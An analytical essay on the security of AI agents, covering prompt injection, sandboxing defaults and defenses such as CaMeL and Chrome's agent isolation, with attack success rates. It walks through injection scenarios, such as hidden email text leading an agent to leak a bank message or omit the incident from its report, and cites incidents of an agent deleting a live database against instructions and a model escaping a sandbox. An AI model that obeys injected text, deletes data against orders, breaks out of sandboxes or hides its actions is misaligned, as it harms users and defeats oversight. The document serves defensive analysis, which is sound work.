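### Agent incidents in 2025 and 2026

One accident led quickly to a form of isolation. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to change anything. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun automatically separating live databases from development databases. Replit ran both the agent and the databases, so it could protect its customers without asking them to do anything.

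Malicious add-ons have had less effect. In January 2026, researchers at Cisco found that a third-party OpenClaw skill sent out users' data without their knowledge, and VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills the next month. OpenClaw's version 2.0, released at the end of August, still left its sandbox off by default.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the model's role in July, a day after it described how another of its models had escaped a sandbox before release. Millward thought such incidents were probably on customers' minds when Microsoft released its containers in October. They can't have prompted Microsoft to develop the containers, which it had announced in early June, or the agent workspace, which was in preview by December 2025.

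The timing does resemble two earlier cases. Microsoft turned on its firewall after Blaster, and Google extended Site Isolation to all sites after Spectre. Both companies had built these protections beforehand. Sandboxes for agents also exist already, so a single widely reported loss could change defaults within months. If a model broke out of a sandbox, companies could also move toward the stronger boundary of a virtual machine. But the losses so far have mostly affected one company or user at a time, and OpenClaw's example suggests that a popular product can survive a lot of bad publicity without changing its defaults.

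### Available but not on by default

Windows XP came with limited accounts that would have stopped many malicious programs from changing the system, but few households used them. If people treat sandboxes for agents the same way, the ten months it took Microsoft to release its containers will be weak evidence of when most people will have protection.

Several of the main products do leave the choice to the user. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. On Windows it works only inside a Linux environment that the user must install, and otherwise commands run with no sandbox. Even when the user turns it on, Claude Code by default runs commands without it if a component is missing. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes its sandbox as optional, and without it the agent's tools run directly on the user's computer.

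The comparison with limited accounts is weaker in one respect, because isolating agents depends on perhaps twenty companies, which can each change a default in one update. Limited accounts required millions of households to change how they used their computers and to put up with programs that stopped working. Codex CLI already starts with a sandbox that the kernel enforces, and Cowork has confined the code it runs since its first version, so sandboxing by default doesn't seem to make an agent unsellable.

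Whether the rest follow will depend on how much their customers notice the restrictions. Anthropic could turn on Claude Code's sandbox for Mac users as easily as it changed the reviewer in August. For people who run Claude Code directly on Windows, Anthropic would first have to adopt Microsoft's containers or build its own sandbox. In October, Millward listed Claude Code among the agents that did not yet support the containers but would.

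## The case that the comparison fails

The objection to comparing agents with early PCs is that agents have no equivalent of Windows NT to move to. By 1995 Microsoft had been selling NT, which had full process isolation, for two years, and the remaining task was to move people and their programs to it. But even if every company turned on a sandbox for its agents, a stranger's e-mail could still make an agent misuse the mailbox it was working in.

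The argument depends on two claims. One is that a language model reads instructions and data in a single stream, so nothing inside it can separate them the way a page table separates the memory of different programs. The other is that a boundary around the agent can't stop it from misusing authority that its task requires. If both claims are right, the sixteen years between the 80386 and Windows XP are a poor guide to agents, because people in those years were waiting for a protection that already existed.

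### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary computers also keep instructions and data in the same memory, which let the Blaster worm make a Windows service run part of a message as code. Hardware designers could fix this by letting memory pages be marked as data, because a processor fetches instructions and data in separate steps.

A language model has no separate step for fetching instructions. The user's request, a web page and a stranger's e-mail all reach it as tokens in one sequence, and any of them can affect what it outputs next. The runtime can label the e-mail as data, but the label is also text, and training only makes the model tend to follow it. Pirch and colleagues describe this as a harder version of the problem that data pages solved, and know of no widely adopted solution.

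A developer also cannot stop the e-mail from influencing the output, since a summary has to depend on the text it summarizes. Sometimes the user even wants the agent to follow instructions in the data. If a landlord writes "please send me the meter reading by Friday" and the user asks the agent to deal with it, the landlord's sentence is both data and an instruction. Whether the agent should act on it depends on who wrote it and what the user meant.

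### An agent that answers mail

Suppose a user lets an agent read a mailbox and send replies, and asks it to answer the morning's mail. One message, apparently from a conference organizer, contains hidden text telling the agent to find the latest message from the user's bank and include it in the reply. The agent runs in a perfect sandbox that allows it only to read and send mail.

The sandbox prevents the agent from:

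- opening letters and photographs stored elsewhere on the computer;
- running other programs, or installing one that starts at every login;
- connecting to any server except the mail provider's;
- changing the sandbox's rules.

The agent can still:

- send the bank's message to the stranger;
- forward a password-reset code that gives the stranger access to another account;
- agree to a payment or a meeting in the user's name;
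- send the hidden text to everyone the user has written to, much as ILOVEYOU spread;
- leave the incident out of its report to the user.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can leak data in a plausible-looking message. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, describe the general problem as abuse that combines individually permitted capabilities. The agent is allowed to read the bank's message and to reply to the organizer, but doing one after the other leaks the message. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, all four agents, including the one inside a container, sent messages to outsiders without permission.

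Stricter rules help up to a point. If the agent may reply only to the person who wrote to it, it can't spread the hidden text to the user's contacts, but it can still leak the bank's message to the stranger, because the stranger wrote to it. If it may read only the message it is answering, the bank's message is safe, but the agent can't answer a friend who asks whether they agreed on Tuesday or Wednesday, because the answer is in an older message.

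### Five problems with no ready defense

Li and colleagues identify five problems for which no operating-system defense transfers to agents, because each defense relies on something that agents lack.

| Area | What an operating system relies on | What happens in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | The kernel writes the log, out of reach of the programs it records | The agent's own tools can change the record of what it did |
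| Saved sessions | The saved state is genuine | All three coding agents tested loaded a forged record as a message from the user |
| Clock | Programs can't set the time | The date and time arrive as text |
| Errors | A failed operation returns a code | A failed tool call returns text, which can influence the next action |
| Resource limits | A program that reaches its limit only runs out of a resource | Tokens also cost money, so using them up is a financial loss |

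The clock problem depended on the source of the false time. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the model could run a command to check the real date. But when a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

These problems support the objection less than one might expect. Li and colleagues say that a defense becomes possible once developers restore the missing property, for example with a log that the agent can't write to or a clock that tool output can't set. Both are ordinary engineering tasks, and a company could also cap what an agent spends. Only the problem with error messages comes directly from mixing instructions and data. Li and colleagues leave prompt injection out of the five because they consider it an old kind of attack under a new name.

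### CaMeL

The most developed defense against prompt injection, CaMeL, uses software outside the model to separate instructions from data, and leaves the model unchanged. Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, introduced it in 2025. CaMeL uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the contents of mail or web pages. It writes a short program for the task, which an interpreter runs. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.

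Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example of such a program, which tells Bob about a meeting:

1. Read the messages in a chat channel.
2. Ask the quarantined model to find Bob's e-mail address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward all the user's mail to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the quarantined model can't add one. But the attacker may still be able to make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call. A policy that accepts only recipients from trusted sources would stop the agent from sending anything to the stranger, but it would also block the email to Bob, because his real address came from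 the same untrusted messages.

The privileged model could handle the morning's mail by writing a program that drafts each reply using only the message it answers and sends the reply to that message's sender. The organizer's hidden text could then spoil only the reply to the organizer. But the program could not answer the friend's question about Tuesday or Wednesday unless the privileged model had anticipated that some replies would require searching older mail.

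### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks involving mail, banking, chat and travel, with attacks hidden in the data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints the results that CaMeL's developers published. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high model, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the category, and 1 of 963 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only about half the tasks in three categories and 1.4% of the travel tasks.

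Other tests of CaMeL have found lower completion rates. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran it with an adapted version of its code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw's own system, which keeps an agent's usual loop, completed 59 but was not quite as secure. CaMeL completed 49 tasks when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

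In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same industrial maintenance tasks with and without CaMeL. CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures occurred because the program was fixed before the model had seen any data. An ordinary agent can change its plan when it finds something unexpected in a file, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program.

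Those tests ran CaMeL without any policies, so they probably understate how much full protection reduces performance. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

Planning ahead is harder still when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the program has to allow for every window that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. An attacker may also be able to influence which branch runs. If a program pays a bill only when it is overdue, a false due date can trigger the payment, although it can't add a new action.

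### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. One agent read the sites, and a coordinating agent put the resulting text into its request to a third agent that handled chat messages. Each agent used CaMeL, but the third treated the whole request, including an instruction hidden on one of the websites, as coming from its user. So it planned to send a malicious link to someone else. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing data between agents separately from instructions. No attack succeeded afterwards, but the fix reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

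Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap in CaMeL, which marks a variable as secret if secret information causes the program to change it, but not if secret information causes the program to leave it unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "rich" and the program changes it to "poor" only when the user's bank balance is low. If the variable still contains "rich" afterward, it reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL treats it as public.

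They built a similar system without this gap and proved its central guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the agent's plan had declared untrusted data trustworthy. The proof can't prevent such declarations because some tasks require them. An agent that pays an invoice, for example, has to accept the amount written on it.

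By 2026, researchers had separated instructions from data well enough to block nearly every attack in these tests, which weakens the claim that nobody knows a secure design. But the separation works best for tasks a model can plan in advance, and many people want agents for tasks they can't specify precisely enough for that.

### Chrome's limits on websites

Google took a more flexible approach when it added an agent to Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google extends the idea behind Site Isolation, which keeps websites out of each other's data, to an agent that has to use several sites at once. Each task has two lists of sites. The agent may read pages from sites on the first list, and may read, click and type on sites on the second.

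Suppose a user asks the agent to buy the ingredients for a recipe. Chrome lets the agent read the recipe site, and both read and act on the grocer's site. If the recipe page contains an advertisement from a third site, Chrome doesn't show it to the model. If a comment on the page contains an instruction to open the user's webmail, a gating function must approve that site before the agent can open it. The function doesn't receive the comment, so it compares the request only with the user's task and should refuse. Chrome also checks any web address the model writes against known public addresses, because an attacker could get the model to hide private data in an address and send it out by visiting the page.

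A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before it happens. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. Google based this design partly on CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL, Chrome lets the main model read untrusted pages and change its plan as it goes, which makes the model useful for more tasks but leaves it open to injection.

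The browser enforces the two lists in code, but a model helps decide which sites to add to them, so the protection is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt but less reliable than Site Isolation. The first version tracked only the sites the agent could act on.

These limits would do little for the user with the morning's mail. The agent has to read and act on the webmail site, which contains both the stranger's message and the bank's. Chrome would keep the agent away from the bank's website, but site boundaries can't separate two messages on the same site. Chrome also tries to ask the user before the agent sends a message, so the final protection is a permission prompt, with the weaknesses that Microsoft and Anthropic found.

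### How far training has reduced attacks

Companies also train models to ignore injected instructions, and this worked much better in 2026 than many people expected. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 949 attacks without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and none against GPT-5.5.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks matter more for agents because they arrive in outside material such as web pages and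 e-mail.

The results depend heavily on the test. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

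Even a very low attack success rate differs from an enforced boundary. When a page table blocks a program from another program's memory, repeating the attempt doesn't help. An attack on a model has some chance of working each time, so an attacker can keep trying or send the same message to many people. If GPT-6 Sol's score means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed, a stranger who sent one to 10,000 people with such agents would succeed about 287 times. The real number might be lower, because test attacks are probably better than most real ones, but an attacker could also choose the most effective attack.

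Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success more slowly than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, attackers would have succeeded in about 79% of cases after eight attempts, but reaching that rate took 200. Some situations must therefore be much harder to exploit than others. This is encouraging for the harder situations, but nobody can identify them from an average.

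A result of zero doesn't prove a model is immune either. Although all 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, even for attacks of the same kind. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed, and they cite a large public competition in which every leading model tested sometimes failed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test of long office tasks, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor sells security services.

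Enforced boundaries have flaws too, as the escapes from sandboxes show. But when engineers find a flaw in a boundary, they can usually correct the code and check that the route is closed. Training an agent to resist attacks offers no such check. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated.

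### The same limit on older systems

Older systems never solved the problem of programs misusing their user's authority either. A malicious game on Windows NT could still delete its user's letters. The claim that a secure design existed in 1995 is therefore true of memory protection but not of a program's access to its user's files.

Li and colleagues classify prompt injection as a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into using authority the attacker lacks. Researchers had studied such attacks long before language models existed. They developed capabilities, which are rights to use particular resources, partly to prevent these attacks. CaMeL applies the same idea to the values in an agent's program.

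Pirch and colleagues' comparison of the model to a computer's user supports the same conclusion. People also receive instructions and information in the same messages and sometimes can't tell an honest request from a trick, as ILOVEYOU showed. Operating systems therefore limit the damage that a deceived user can do.

This is a good argument for sandboxes, but it doesn't fully answer the mail example, because the user wants the agent to read and send mail. An ordinary mail program has the same rights, but it doesn't choose its next action from the wording of a stranger's message. An attacker would normally need to find a bug to make it leak the bank's message, and the program's maker could fix that bug. An agent can leak the message even if all its software works as designed.

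Older systems could also treat a person's actions as evidence of what they wanted, as Chrome did when someone chose a file to upload. That is harder with an agent, because people use agents to avoid making each choice themselves. CaMeL can derive some limits from the user's original request, but it is hard to tell from "answer this morning's mail" which older messages the agent should read.

The objection is therefore strong against using memory protection as a precedent for prompt injection. It is weaker against a comparison with programs' access to their users' files, since PCs have not solved that problem either. The main difference is that an attacker usually had to persuade a PC user to run a program before misusing their files, whereas an attacker may only need to send a message to an agent that reads its user's mail.
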